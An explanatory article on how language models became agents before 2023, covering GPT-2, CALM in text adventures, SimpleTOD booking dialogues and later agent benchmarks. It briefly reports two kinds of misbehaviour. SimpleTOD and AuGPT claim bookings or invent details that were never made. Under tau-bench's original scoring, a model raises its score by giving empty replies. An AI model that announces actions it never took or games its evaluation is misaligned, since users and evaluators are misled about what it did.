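# How language models were turned into agents before 2023: from GPT-2 to ReAct

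## What a next-token predictor lacks as an agent

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (usually a word or part of one) in a text. An agent is a system that pursues a task by repeatedly receiving observations, choosing actions and seeing their results. Between 2019 and the end of 2022, researchers used language models to build agents that played text adventures, took restaurant bookings, searched the web and planned a robot's errands, but a language model with only its initial training could do none of this alone.

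### Predicting the next token

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, start from the chain rule of probability. For a text x made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, the rule splits the probability of the whole text into a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A neural network computes these factors. The first stage of training, called pre-training, adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters or weights, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. To produce new text, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The program can always take the most likely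 token, or it can sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Radford and colleagues asked GPT-2 "Who wrote the book the origin of species?" and got "Charles Darwin", to which the model assigned a probability of 83.4%. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Charles" had a probability of 0.90 as the first token and "Darwin" had a probability of 0.93 after "Charles". The product is about 0.84, so a program that sampled tokens from these probabilities would give a different answer roughly one time in six.

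The same procedure wrongly produced "California" as the largest US state by land mass, with a probability of 59.2%. The probability reflects how well an answer fits the patterns of the training text, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer is true. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of Natural Questions, a large set of factual questions.

GPT-2 was interesting for other work because a user could set it a task in plain text. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, the model wrote something like a summary. Without that hint, its score for word overlap with a human summary fell by 6.4 points. The summaries were poor, barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, but a few characters of input had changed which task the model performed.

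### From text to action

Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a 2026 lecture, takes the example of a user who wants all the research papers in a downloads folder moved to another directory and renamed by date. A bare model may reply with a perfectly good command for moving files, and no file will move. Something has to run the command. That something is an outer program, ordinary code around the model, and with it in place the exchange becomes a loop:

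1. The outer program gives the model the request and a description of the commands available.
2. The model writes a command that lists the folder's contents.
3. The outer program recognises the command, runs it, and adds the resulting file names to the text. These names are the observation.
4. The model continues the longer text with a command that moves and renames a file. The outer program runs that too and adds the result, which may be an error message.
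5. Once the model writes ordinary text with no command in it, the outer program shows that text to the user and stops.

As Lambert puts it, "The model's only power is emitting tokens." In their survey *Augmented Language Models*, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) observe that a model can write Python code to do a sum or to move a robot arm, and that there is no apparent difference from the model's side. Whether the code changes anything in the world depends on what the model's output is connected to.

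The outer program also determines which actions are available, how much of each result the model reads, and when an attempt ends. These settings can matter as much as the model. Lambert reports a 2026 NVIDIA experiment in which the same model, before further training, scored 3.8% on a software-repair benchmark with one outer program and 34.6% with another.

### What was missing

A language model assigns probabilities to every possible text, but an environment accepts only some commands. Shunyu Yao, in *Research Statement*, contrasts an agent for Atari video games, which has tens of fixed actions, with a web agent that could type billions of different search queries. Plausible text is not always admissible, as GPT-2's results on LAMBADA show on a small scale. This test asks for the final word of a passage, and Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers could have continued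 the sentence but could not have ended it. Adding a filter for very common words raised accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24% without further training.

A language model on its own cannot observe the current state of its environment. It computes its output from the text in its input and from weights that were fixed when training ended. If the input doesn't list the files in a directory, the model can only guess likely names. Researchers call such guesses hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the model's sources or the facts do not support.

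Facts that change are a similar problem. GPT-2's training data contained no links created after December 2017. The model correctly answered "John Kelly" when asked who headed the US Department of Homeland Security in 2017. If the question had asked about the current head, the model would have had no way to tell what year it was. Lambert gives a similar example, "Who is the president today?", which a model alone may get wrong but a single web search would answer.

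GPT-2 also had a short memory. Its context window, the text it could take in at once, held 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 English words. Every action and observation in the loop makes the text longer, so a long attempt soon exceeds this window, and the outer program has to cut or condense the earlier part. The model retains nothing of what is cut, because running it does not change its weights. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, compared what a model retains from training to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the contents of its context window to working memory.

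Finally, pre-training scores a model one token at a time, and the formula above doesn't measure whether the finished text achieved anything. In the summary test, Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences, so they decided when the summary was done. An agent has to decide for itself when its task is done and notice when a step has failed.

### Three ways of adapting a model

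One remedy is to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. For an agent the examples are recordings of people doing the task, and the method is then behaviour cloning. If oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ the action the person took, training raises the sum over all steps of

log p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

Behaviour cloning is next-token prediction restricted to the actions. Lambert notes that developers today exclude the text that tools return from the training loss, because the model should learn to use the outside system rather than predict it. Behaviour cloning quickly teaches the format of valid commands, but it needs people to record the demonstrations and gives little guidance in situations that no demonstrator encountered.

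Reinforcement learning trains the model directly on outcomes. The model makes many attempts, each is scored, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from the environment, such as a check that a booking went through. It can also come from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer (the mathematics appears below, with InstructGPT). Either way, a model that never succeeds gives the method nothing to reinforce. Casey Chu, who worked on the agent that OpenAI released in July 2025, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that a model must manage "basic completion of tasks" before reinforcement learning starts. The team had needed two to three years to reach that point with web pages.

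Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the input, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. Setting up a new task takes minutes. But the examples take up part of the context window, and the model must process them again on every run. Mialon and colleagues add that a model can benefit from only as many examples as will fit in the window.

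### Larger models and written-out reasoning

Few-shot prompting became practical as models grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 540 billion in Google's PaLM in 2022. Radford and colleagues had already used the technique with GPT-2, prompting it with pairs of English and French sentences to make it translate. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than those produced by replacing each word using a dictionary. With GPT-3, the results became good enough for people to rely on, and by 2023 Mialon and colleagues described prompting as a dominant way of applying language models. For people building agents, a handful of written examples might now replace a training set.

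In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularised a variant, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include the steps that lead to the answer. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard prompt would give only the answer, 11, whereas the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes similar steps for the next problem, predicting each one from text that includes the earlier steps.

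Mialon and colleagues collected results on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. The two "davinci" models in the table are OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family.

| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought | With chain of thought and a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6% | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7% | 63.1% | 65.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% |

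The calculator added four points at most, which suggests that arithmetic slips caused few of the remaining errors. Most of the gain came from splitting the problem into steps. According to research that the survey cites, chain of thought generally needed a model of more than 100 billion parameters unless the model was fine-tuned for it, so GPT-2 would have been too small. Mialon and colleagues leave open whether the models really reason or whether the extra text makes the right answer a likelier continuation. Chain of thought is also limited for an agent because nothing in it checks a step against an outside source, so it can be fluent and wrong about the world.

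### Agents before language models

Yao's doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), distinguishes agents that use a language model to reason from earlier agents, which depended on extensive hand-written rules or extensive training. According to a set of slides with the same title, the older approaches needed millions of lines of rules or millions of training iterations. Yao adds that the results were hard to generalise.

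The most direct forerunner of today's web agents was *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), a reinforcement learning platform in which agents used web pages through low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that an agent would get the same pages on every attempt. Agents trained by behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks.

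Rare rewards made training difficult. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions needed to book a flight or reply to an email. If a booking takes six correct clicks in order, with ten things to click each time, random clicking succeeds once in a million attempts. The failed attempts give the agent no hint of which clicks were right.

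In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, an agent trained on automatically generated instructions reached 100% success on several difficult simulated tasks without any human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could therefore master a given set of web forms, but transferring the skill elsewhere was harder. In the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Yao recalls that OpenAI mastered the video game Dota with reinforcement learning but never came close to solving web navigation, and that agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao attributes this to their lack of prior knowledge. An agent that starts from random weights has to learn by trial and error what a "departure date" is, and may have to start over on a site that words the label differently.

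Karpathy, a co-author of *World of Bits*, now thinks the project came "way too early", and told Patel that the language model had to come first. He was also dismissive of the agents of October 2025, and although he reversed that verdict two months later, according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the reversal didn't change his judgment of the 2017 project. OpenAI's 2025 team gave the computer-use part of its agent the code name "World of Bits 2". When Sequoia Capital asked what had changed since the original, Chu credited scale and guessed at 100,000 times more computation. His guess combines pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from knowledge of language.

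Not everyone accepts that language has to come first. Patel raised an argument with Karpathy that is associated with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, that animals make sense of the world without learning from text. Karpathy replied that animals owe much of this ability to evolution, as with a zebra that runs within minutes of birth. In another interview with Sequoia Capital, David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, described his plan for an agent that starts out knowing nothing and learns only from experience. He predicted strong evidence for this approach within a year. If it works, pre-training on text will look like a shortcut that researchers happened to find first.

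Pre-training alone was not enough, either. Yao began using GPT-2 to play text-based games in 2019. According to *The Second Half*, the agent still needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and it could not apply what it had learned to a new one.

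## Playing text adventures with GPT-2: CALM

A text adventure is a computer game that prints a description of the player's surroundings, takes a typed command such as "open mailbox", and prints the result. These games were a convenient first test for agents built on language models because the observations and actions are both text and the game keeps score. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) introduced CALM, the Contextual Action Language Model, which came out of Yao's experiments with GPT-2.

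In Zork I, the best-known text adventure, the player explores an underground empire, collects treasures and puts them in a trophy case, for up to 350 points. The game recognises 697 words, which allows 697⁴, or about 236 billion, four-word commands. Nearly all of them are useless, such as "north a" and "eat troll with egg". Yao and colleagues call a command admissible if the game can parse it and it changes the state of the game. Only a tiny fraction of commands are admissible at any moment, and fewer still earn points.

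Earlier agents could get a list of the admissible commands at each step from Jericho, a collection of human-written text games for testing agents. Jericho finds these commands by trying combinations of verbs and objects, checking whether each one changes the game's internal state, and then restoring the saved position. Researchers call this list a handicap, in the golf sense of an allowance for the weaker player. Most other environments don't provide such a list, so CALM was designed to generate a usable one with a language model.

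### Proposing commands and choosing between them

CALM divides the work between two networks. GPT-2 proposes 30 commands, and a second network, which learns from the game's score, chooses one.

To teach GPT-2 what commands look like, Yao and colleagues collected 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets regularly to play text games together. The transcripts cover 590 games. The players were experienced but often new to the game in front of them, and they made plenty of mistakes. The researchers stripped out the chat, the typos and commands such as "save", which left 223,527 examples. Each one pairs a command with the context cₜ = (oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), meaning the previous observation, the previous command and the current observation. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained GPT-2 of 117 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the largest version, to minimise

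L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(a | c)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the examples. This is behaviour cloning with a very short memory. To compensate, the outer program issues "look" and "inventory" for the agent and adds the replies to each observation, so the model's input at least includes the player's location and possessions.

During play, CALM builds commands token by token using beam search, which keeps the 40 most likely candidates at each step, and then takes the top 30. A small classifier uses the game's replies to filter out commands that the game has rejected.

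The likeliest command is only what a ClubFloyd player might have typed, which need not earn any points. The second network, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network or DRRN, therefore estimates a value Q(o, a) for each candidate: the points the agent can expect if it issues command a after observation o, with later points counting for less. When a command earns a reward r and leads to a new observation o′, training reduces the squared error

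(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

The first two terms are a revised estimate: the points just earned plus γ times the highest value among the commands now available, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The maximum is taken only over the commands GPT-2 proposes. Repeated updates pass value back from the commands that score to the earlier commands that make scoring possible. In one recorded game of Zork I, "open window" earned no points but had a learned value of 19.91, because the next command, "west", took the player through the window into the kitchen for ten points. To keep exploring, the agent samples a command with probability proportional to exp(Q) instead of always choosing the one with the highest value.

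The researchers kept GPT-2's weights fixed during this second stage so that it wouldn't overfit to one game. They used the same fine-tuned GPT-2 for every game, but trained a new DRRN on each one for a million steps.

### A rug and an egg

Yao and colleagues illustrate the method with Zork's living room, which contains a trophy case, a large rug and a door nailed shut. The useful command is "move rug", because it uncovers a trap door that the room's description doesn't mention. For comparison, they built a version of CALM without GPT-2. This version counted the word pairs in the players' commands and combined common verbs with the nouns in the room description. It suggested "open door", "lock room" and "knock on door", while GPT-2's list included "open case", "turn on lantern" and "move rug". People who play these games tend to move rugs, and GPT-2 had learned to suggest the same.

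It did so unreliably. The paper's appendix lists GPT-2's proposals for a slightly different visit to the same room, just after the player picks up a sword. They include "get rug", "take rug" and "wear sword", but neither "move rug" nor "push rug". Two commands after the rug has moved, the player is in the dark and about to be eaten by a monster called a grue. The right command is "turn on lantern". GPT-2's thirty suggestions include "sing", "sleep" and "turn off lamp", but not that one, so the DRRN, which can only choose from GPT-2's suggestions, can't pick it.

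The values could also be odd. In Zork, taking a jewelled egg from a tree earns five points. In the recorded game, the DRRN gave "get egg" a value of 17.03, "take egg" 17.02 and "eat egg" 16.99. The exponential rule gave each about a one-in-three chance, and the agent tried to eat the egg. The game printed a message that the egg would probably disagree with the player, but it also picked up the egg for the player and awarded the same five points as for taking it. A few moves later the agent dropped the egg behind the house, although treasures earn more points in the trophy case.

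### Results on 28 unseen games

Yao and colleagues tested CALM on 28 Jericho games and kept transcripts of those games out of GPT-2's fine-tuning data. They trained five agents per game from different random seeds, averaged each agent's score over its last 100 attempts, and divided by the game's maximum score. They compared CALM with three outside agents: NAIL, which follows hand-written rules; the DRRN on its own, which chooses from Jericho's list of admissible commands; and KG-A2C, which builds a graph of facts about the game and also relies on that list while it learns.

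| Agent | Uses the list of admissible commands? | Average share of maximum score | Zork I, out of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM with GPT-2 | No | 9.4% | 30.4 |
| CALM with word-pair counts | No | 5.5% | 24.8 |
| NAIL | No | 5.6% | 10.3 |
| KG-A2C | Yes | 10.8% | 34.0 |
| DRRN alone | Yes | 13.0% | 32.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 69% relative improvement over the previous best method, NAIL. The absolute gain was 3.8 percentage points. Three games, *Detective*, *Inhumane* and *Snacktime*, account for all of it, while gains and losses across the other 25 roughly cancel out. CALM scored no points on nine games.

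More surprisingly, CALM beat both agents with the handicap on eight of the 28 games. Yao and colleagues suggest that a complete list of admissible commands includes many useless ones. "Throw egg at sword" is admissible in Zork, but no sensible player would type it, and an agent given the full list has to spend time learning that it is useless. GPT-2's list was incomplete, but it also left out many of the useless commands.

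### What each part contributed

The researchers then removed or changed one part at a time. They ran most of these variants only once per game, so small differences mean little, but several effects were large.

GPT-2 without fine-tuning failed completely, because it did not produce commands that the games could parse. The same architecture, trained only on the ClubFloyd transcripts, averaged 6.8%, compared with 9.4% when it was first pre-trained on web text. Pre-training mattered more on Zork I, where the score fell from 30.4 to 11.3 without it. The amount of game-specific data had less effect. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on only a fifth of the transcripts still averaged 8.1%, so it needed fairly few examples to learn the format and habits of play.

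Replacing the DRRN with random choice among GPT-2's 30 commands cut the average score to 1.8%, so most of the score depended on the DRRN's practice in each game. When GPT-2 suggested only ten commands, the average was 5.6%, hardly better than with word-pair counts, because its first suggestions were mostly common commands such as "east". GPT-2's advantage came from longer commands further down the list, such as "open case with key".

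The DRRN also did not reliably repeat the best score it reached on each game. If it had, its average would have been 14.7%, higher than that of any agent in the table, so the proposals allowed better play than the learning method could sustain.

### Replacing the words with codes

If most of the score comes from practice, the agent may not need to understand much of what it reads. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*. They took the DRRN without GPT-2, gave it Jericho's list of admissible commands, and replaced every observation and command with a code. "Move rug", for example, became 0x3a04. Each code determined a fixed random vector, so the network received unrelated vectors for two descriptions that differed by only one word.

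The agent did slightly better with codes, averaging 25% of the maximum score across 12 Jericho games, compared with 21% with the real text. Its score nearly doubled on *Pentari* and fell only on *Zork I*, from 39.4 to 35.5. When the researchers varied the games' random events from one attempt to the next, both versions scored about 17%, so reading English still gave the agent no advantage.

Another variant kept the real words but cut each observation down to the name of the location, and its score dropped to 12%. The agent needed the detail in the text to tell situations apart, but it didn't need to understand that detail, because it could memorise which command had worked in each situation. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the test as much as to the agent. The test trained and scored agents on the same mostly predictable game, with a short list of commands to choose from, which made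 memorising effective.

Learning to represent the meaning of the text helped when agents moved to a new game. The researchers trained agents on Zork I, froze the part that reads text, and let them learn Zork III for 10,000 steps. The coded agent scored about 0.3 points out of 7, and the ordinary DRRN did even worse. A third agent, which had also learned to infer the command that came between two successive observations, scored about 1. Agents trained from scratch on Zork III for ten times as long scored only about 0.4. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), concluded that language understanding helps with some of the challenges in these games, plain codes suffice for others, and an agent can benefit from having both.

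A good score is therefore weak evidence that CALM's agent understood the game. The coded-text experiment tested only the part of the system that chooses among commands. GPT-2 took no part in it, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's knowledge of English was useless. In CALM, GPT-2 produces the list of commands, and the drop from 9.4% to 6.8% without pre-training suggests that knowledge of language helped there.

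### GPT-2 as the game

Nick Walton's *AI Dungeon 2* (2019) reversed the roles, with a person typing the commands and GPT-2 writing the story in response. This removed the problem of admissible commands, since the model could continue from anything the player typed. But Yao and colleagues note that the stories lost consistency over many steps. Zork's program records where every object is, while GPT-2 has only the text in its context window. Other researchers kept GPT-2 as the player and moved it to ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, which is discussed below with ReAct.

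### Text games in 2025 and 2026

Today's chatbots read the whole history of the attempt and write the next command themselves, with no separate network to choose commands and no practice on the game. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them this way on 25 games from Infocom, the company that published Zork. Within 500 commands, OpenAI's GPT-5 made 37.8% progress on average, and 70.0% when it also had the official hint booklets. These figures aren't comparable with CALM's 9.4%, because they measure essential puzzles solved instead of points, and the models could return to any earlier position. Failures tended to come late, when the history had grown very long. Models acted as if they had picked up objects that they hadn't, or walked in circles. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then had trouble getting down, although they only had to reverse the directions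 in their history.

In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play Zork I with its original scoring, for up to 500 moves or until the player died. On average they got less than 10% of the 350 points, about the same as CALM, though CALM had practised for a million steps. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75. Instructions drawn from the game's manual made no difference. ChatGPT 5.2 went back several times to open a mailbox that it had already emptied. Gerrits takes such repetition as a sign that the models cannot monitor their own thinking, but the study did not compare them with people. Aiken (2026) built a similar test, *zork-bench*, and found that newcomers to Zork who played for an hour got no further than the models.

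Models did far better with more help. *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, a blog post with later updates, describes runs that gave each model the manual, a map and a guide to winning. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 points in 348 actions. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro got almost to the end but could not finish because its character had died earlier. The post's table gives it only 15 points, which doesn't fit that account. A person with the same materials scored the full 350. Each model had only one run.

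Agents have also improved on other Jericho games. Every agent in CALM's comparison scored zero on *9:05*, a short game that awards a single point. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* counts smaller achievements within the game, and Grok 4 earned 86% of them. Wizwand's *Text Adventure Game Playing on Jericho*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an agent called APEX that in May 2026 scored 73 on Zork I (CALM scored 30.4), 322 out of 360 on *Detective* (CALM 289.7) and 46 out of 70 on *Pentari* (CALM 0).

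Zork is an awkward test for modern models because its solutions are all over the internet. Aiken saw models enter a deafeningly loud room and immediately type "echo", the answer to its puzzle, with no sign of having worked it out. *zork-bench* can therefore change the facts of the game, such as by replacing the egg in the tree with a pot of gold under a mushroom.

An unpublished game avoids the problem altogether. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room dungeon written for this purpose in April 2026. Its hardest puzzle is a crank that rotates a room two rooms away. The first model to finish the dungeon was Claude Opus 5, which escaped that August in 76 turns, while perfect play takes 48. The model ran inside an elaborate program that kept a map and made it write down and revise its hypotheses before each command. Its first two theories about the crank were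 wrong. While checking the second, it noticed that a passage had opened to the north, and it corrected its notes.

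## Booking through a database with GPT-2: SimpleTOD

A task-oriented dialogue system talks with a user to get something done, such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. Unlike CALM's agent, which only had to type commands into a game, it has to reply to a person and query a database, because the conversation doesn't contain the train times. In 2020 several groups fine-tuned GPT-2 to do both. The simplest design was SimpleTOD, which Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) at Salesforce presented in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*.

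### The older chain of modules

*SOLOIST* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design of the time as four modules that run in sequence. A language-understanding module extracts the meaning of the user's latest message. A state tracker keeps a running record of what the user wants, called the belief state, which ordinary code uses to search the database. A policy module then picks an action, such as asking about the price range, and a generation module turns the action into a sentence. Commercial tools from Google, Amazon and others used this design, and developers wrote much of the code, rules and templates by hand.

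Researchers usually trained each module separately, so an early mistake carried through to the reply. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues add that the later modules often received only the tracker's record of the user's wishes, not the whole conversation, so they could not recover a wish the tracker had missed.

### One text for the whole chain

SimpleTOD has a single GPT-2-type model write the output of every step into one continuous text. Let Cₜ be the conversation up to the user's latest message in turn t, Bₜ the record of wishes, Dₜ the database result, Aₜ the system's actions and Sₜ its reply. Then

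Bₜ = SimpleTOD(Cₜ)

Aₜ = SimpleTOD(Cₜ, Bₜ, Dₜ)

Sₜ = SimpleTOD(Cₜ, Bₜ, Dₜ, Aₜ)

All three equations use the same model, and each step is next-token prediction on a longer text. Dₜ has no equation because the outer program supplies it. For training, the researchers joined the five segments end to end, put special markers around each segment and before each speaker's words, and fine-tuned the model on the result with the ordinary next-token loss.

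One conversation in the paper's appendix begins with a request for a train to Ely, a small city near Cambridge:

| Segment | Who writes it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | User | "hello, i need a train to ely on sunday please" |
| Wishes | Model | Train: day Sunday, destination Ely |
| Database result | Outer program | 10 matches |
| Actions | Model | State the number of trains; give the times and number of one; offer to book |
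| Reply | Model | A sentence with placeholders: TRAIN leaves PLACE at TIME and arrives in PLACE at TIME |

The model writes the wishes and then the marker that ends that segment. At this point the outer program pauses the model, turns the wishes into a database query and runs it. It adds a summary of the result to the text, mainly the number of matching rows, and the model resumes. (The recorded run comes from a variant that skipped this segment, so the third row of the table follows the paper's general format.)

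With placeholders, the model doesn't have to learn thousands of train numbers and addresses. After the model finishes, the outer program fills in the placeholders from the matching rows, and the user reads that "tr3177 leaves cambridge at 9:50 and arrives in ely at 10:07". When the user then asks to leave from Cambridge and arrive by 13:00, the model writes the whole record again with the two new requirements. It works from the full conversation each time, so it sometimes corrects an earlier mistake.

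### Ten thousand conversations about Cambridge

SimpleTOD was trained on *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and an information clerk in Cambridge. Crowdworkers played both parts. A tourist might have to find a four-star hotel with free wifi, book it for three people, and then find an Australasian restaurant nearby, or a British one if there was none. The clerk searched a real database by filling in a web form. The form's contents also recorded what the tourist wanted, so the researchers got those labels with almost no extra work. About two thirds of the conversations involve more than one domain, such as hotels and taxis.

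Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report three main measures:

- *Joint accuracy* is the share of turns in which every value in the record of wishes exactly matches the label.
- The *inform rate* is the share of conversations in which the system offers a suitable hotel, train or other item for each part of the user's goal.
- The *success rate* is the share in which it also gives all the details the user wanted, such as a phone number.

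SimpleTOD reached 55.76% joint accuracy, just above the previous best of 55.3%. A turn counts as correct only if every value matches its label, and some labels were wrong. In one conversation, the user chose a restaurant called Charlie Chan, but the label was "charlie", so the model's answer, "charlie chan", counted as wrong.

The gains on the other two measures were larger. The baseline was DAMD, an earlier system that also had to produce its own record of the user's wishes.

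| System | Database result in the model's input | Inform rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | Correct result, from the labels | 76.3% | 60.4% |
| SimpleTOD | Correct result, from the labels | 78.1% | 63.4% |
| SimpleTOD | Number of matches for its own query | 81.4% | 69.7% |
| SimpleTOD | None | 84.4% | 70.1% |

The gains of 8.1 and 9.7 points in the paper's abstract come from the last row. With the same database information as DAMD, SimpleTOD gained only 1.8 and 3.0 points.

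### Why less database information helped

SimpleTOD scored best when it wasn't given the database results, which is odd for a booking system. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues blame conflicts between the labels and the database, which spelled some restaurant names differently. The scoring method probably contributed too. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) explain in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* that the scoring program checks replies before their placeholders are filled in. When it finds a placeholder for a restaurant's name, it runs its own database search using the system's record of what the user wants. The model can therefore get credit for a suitable restaurant without having received any search results. With a real user, such a model may offer a table even when no restaurant matches.

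Nekvinda and Dušek also found that 174 of the 1,000 test conversations had goals that appeared in the training or validation data, and that the test included no new values for the model to track, so a system could in principle memorise the database. When they scored 13 systems with the same program, DAMD's inform rate fell from 76.3% to 57.9%, while the rate for SOLOIST, a close relative of SimpleTOD, fell only from 85.5% to 82.3%. They could not obtain SimpleTOD's outputs, so its true lead over DAMD is uncertain.

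### Markers, pre-training and size

The SimpleTOD paper also tested the model without the markers for speakers and for the ends of segments. Joint accuracy fell from 55.76% to 16.79%, and the success rate fell from 70.5% to 10.6%. (These figures come from a corrected version of the dataset, so they differ slightly from the table.) With only one kind of marker, joint accuracy was about 22%. Without the end markers, the model tended to write segments that were far too long.

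Pre-training mattered about as much. A six-layer model that started from random weights reached 16.45% joint accuracy, while the same architecture with pre-trained weights reached 54.54%. Doubling the pre-trained model's layers to 12 raised joint accuracy to 55.76% and the inform rate from 85% to 88%, but lowered the success rate by almost nine points, to 61.7%.

### How far this was tool use

SimpleTOD's model wrote a record of the user's wishes, which determined what the outer program searched for. In that limited sense, the record was a tool call. If the user asked for Sunday and the model wrote "Saturday", the program would look up the wrong trains.

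Everything else about the call was fixed. The system queried the same database once per turn, always at the same point. This meant the model could not leave out a needed query, but the query ran even after the user had said goodbye, and the model could not search again within the turn if nothing matched. In LaMDA, a later chatbot, the model's output determined when to search.

The bookings were even weaker. Later in the Ely conversation, the user asks for eight tickets. SimpleTOD has learned what a clerk says after making a booking, so it replies that the booking was successful and gives a price and a reference number, but it has booked nothing. Nekvinda and Dušek note that the MultiWOZ database has no information about whether a booking is possible. The reference number is the one that the human clerk gave in the original conversation.

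### SOLOIST and AuGPT

Two similar systems, SOLOIST and AuGPT, also paused for a database query but left out the action segment, which reduced labelling. Peng and colleagues trained SOLOIST on about 36,000 other task-oriented conversations before MultiWOZ, and also trained it to detect when a reply or record of wishes had been swapped for one from elsewhere. This helped most when data were scarce. With 50 restaurant conversations for fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.5%, and a larger GPT-2 raised it to 62.5%. Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues (2021), in *AuGPT*, made the swaps harder to detect and created paraphrases of the users' messages by translating them into ten languages and back. On the original MultiWOZ test, the three systems had similar success rates: 70.1% for SimpleTOD and AuGPT, and 72.9% for SOLOIST. Conversations with live users revealed a problem that was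 not apparent from these scores. In a 2020 competition, crowdworkers judged 82.6% of their conversations with AuGPT successful, but only 62.0% counted as successful when the organisers checked AuGPT's statements against the database. In the AuGPT team's own tests, invented values were by far the most common error.

### Customer-service agents in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2-type models continued to improve on MultiWOZ. In *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat and Toshniwal (2024) included the success rate in the training reward and reached an inform rate of 95.2% and a success rate of 84.6%. Kulhánek and colleagues had measured 86.3% and 79.1% for the human clerks' replies, though not necessarily with the same scoring program. Scores above the human clerks' suggest that these measures could no longer distinguish well between strong systems.

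The best-known test today is tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent has a written company policy and a set of tools, and decides which to call, when, and how often. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, counts 15 tools for the retail tasks, seven of which can change the database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies contain all the necessary information, so an agent that announces a booking without making one fails.

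In 2025 the best models on *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton, passed 56% of the tasks. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) report in *J-tau* much higher scores on a revised version of the benchmark, which also has telecom tasks where the agent must guide a customer through repairing a phone connection. They also found that a model could raise its score by failing to answer, because the standard program treated empty replies as technical faults and dropped those attempts if the replies stayed empty.

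| Model | Airline, original scoring | Airline, corrected | Retail, corrected | Telecom, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 93.3% | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

Under the original scoring, the smallest model in the table had the best airline result. Yano and colleagues also judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In some, the customer's instructions did not specify which payment card to use, so the agent could pass only by guessing the card in the answer key. After fixing these tasks and translating the benchmark into Japanese, they tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which passed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of retail and 99.4% of telecom.

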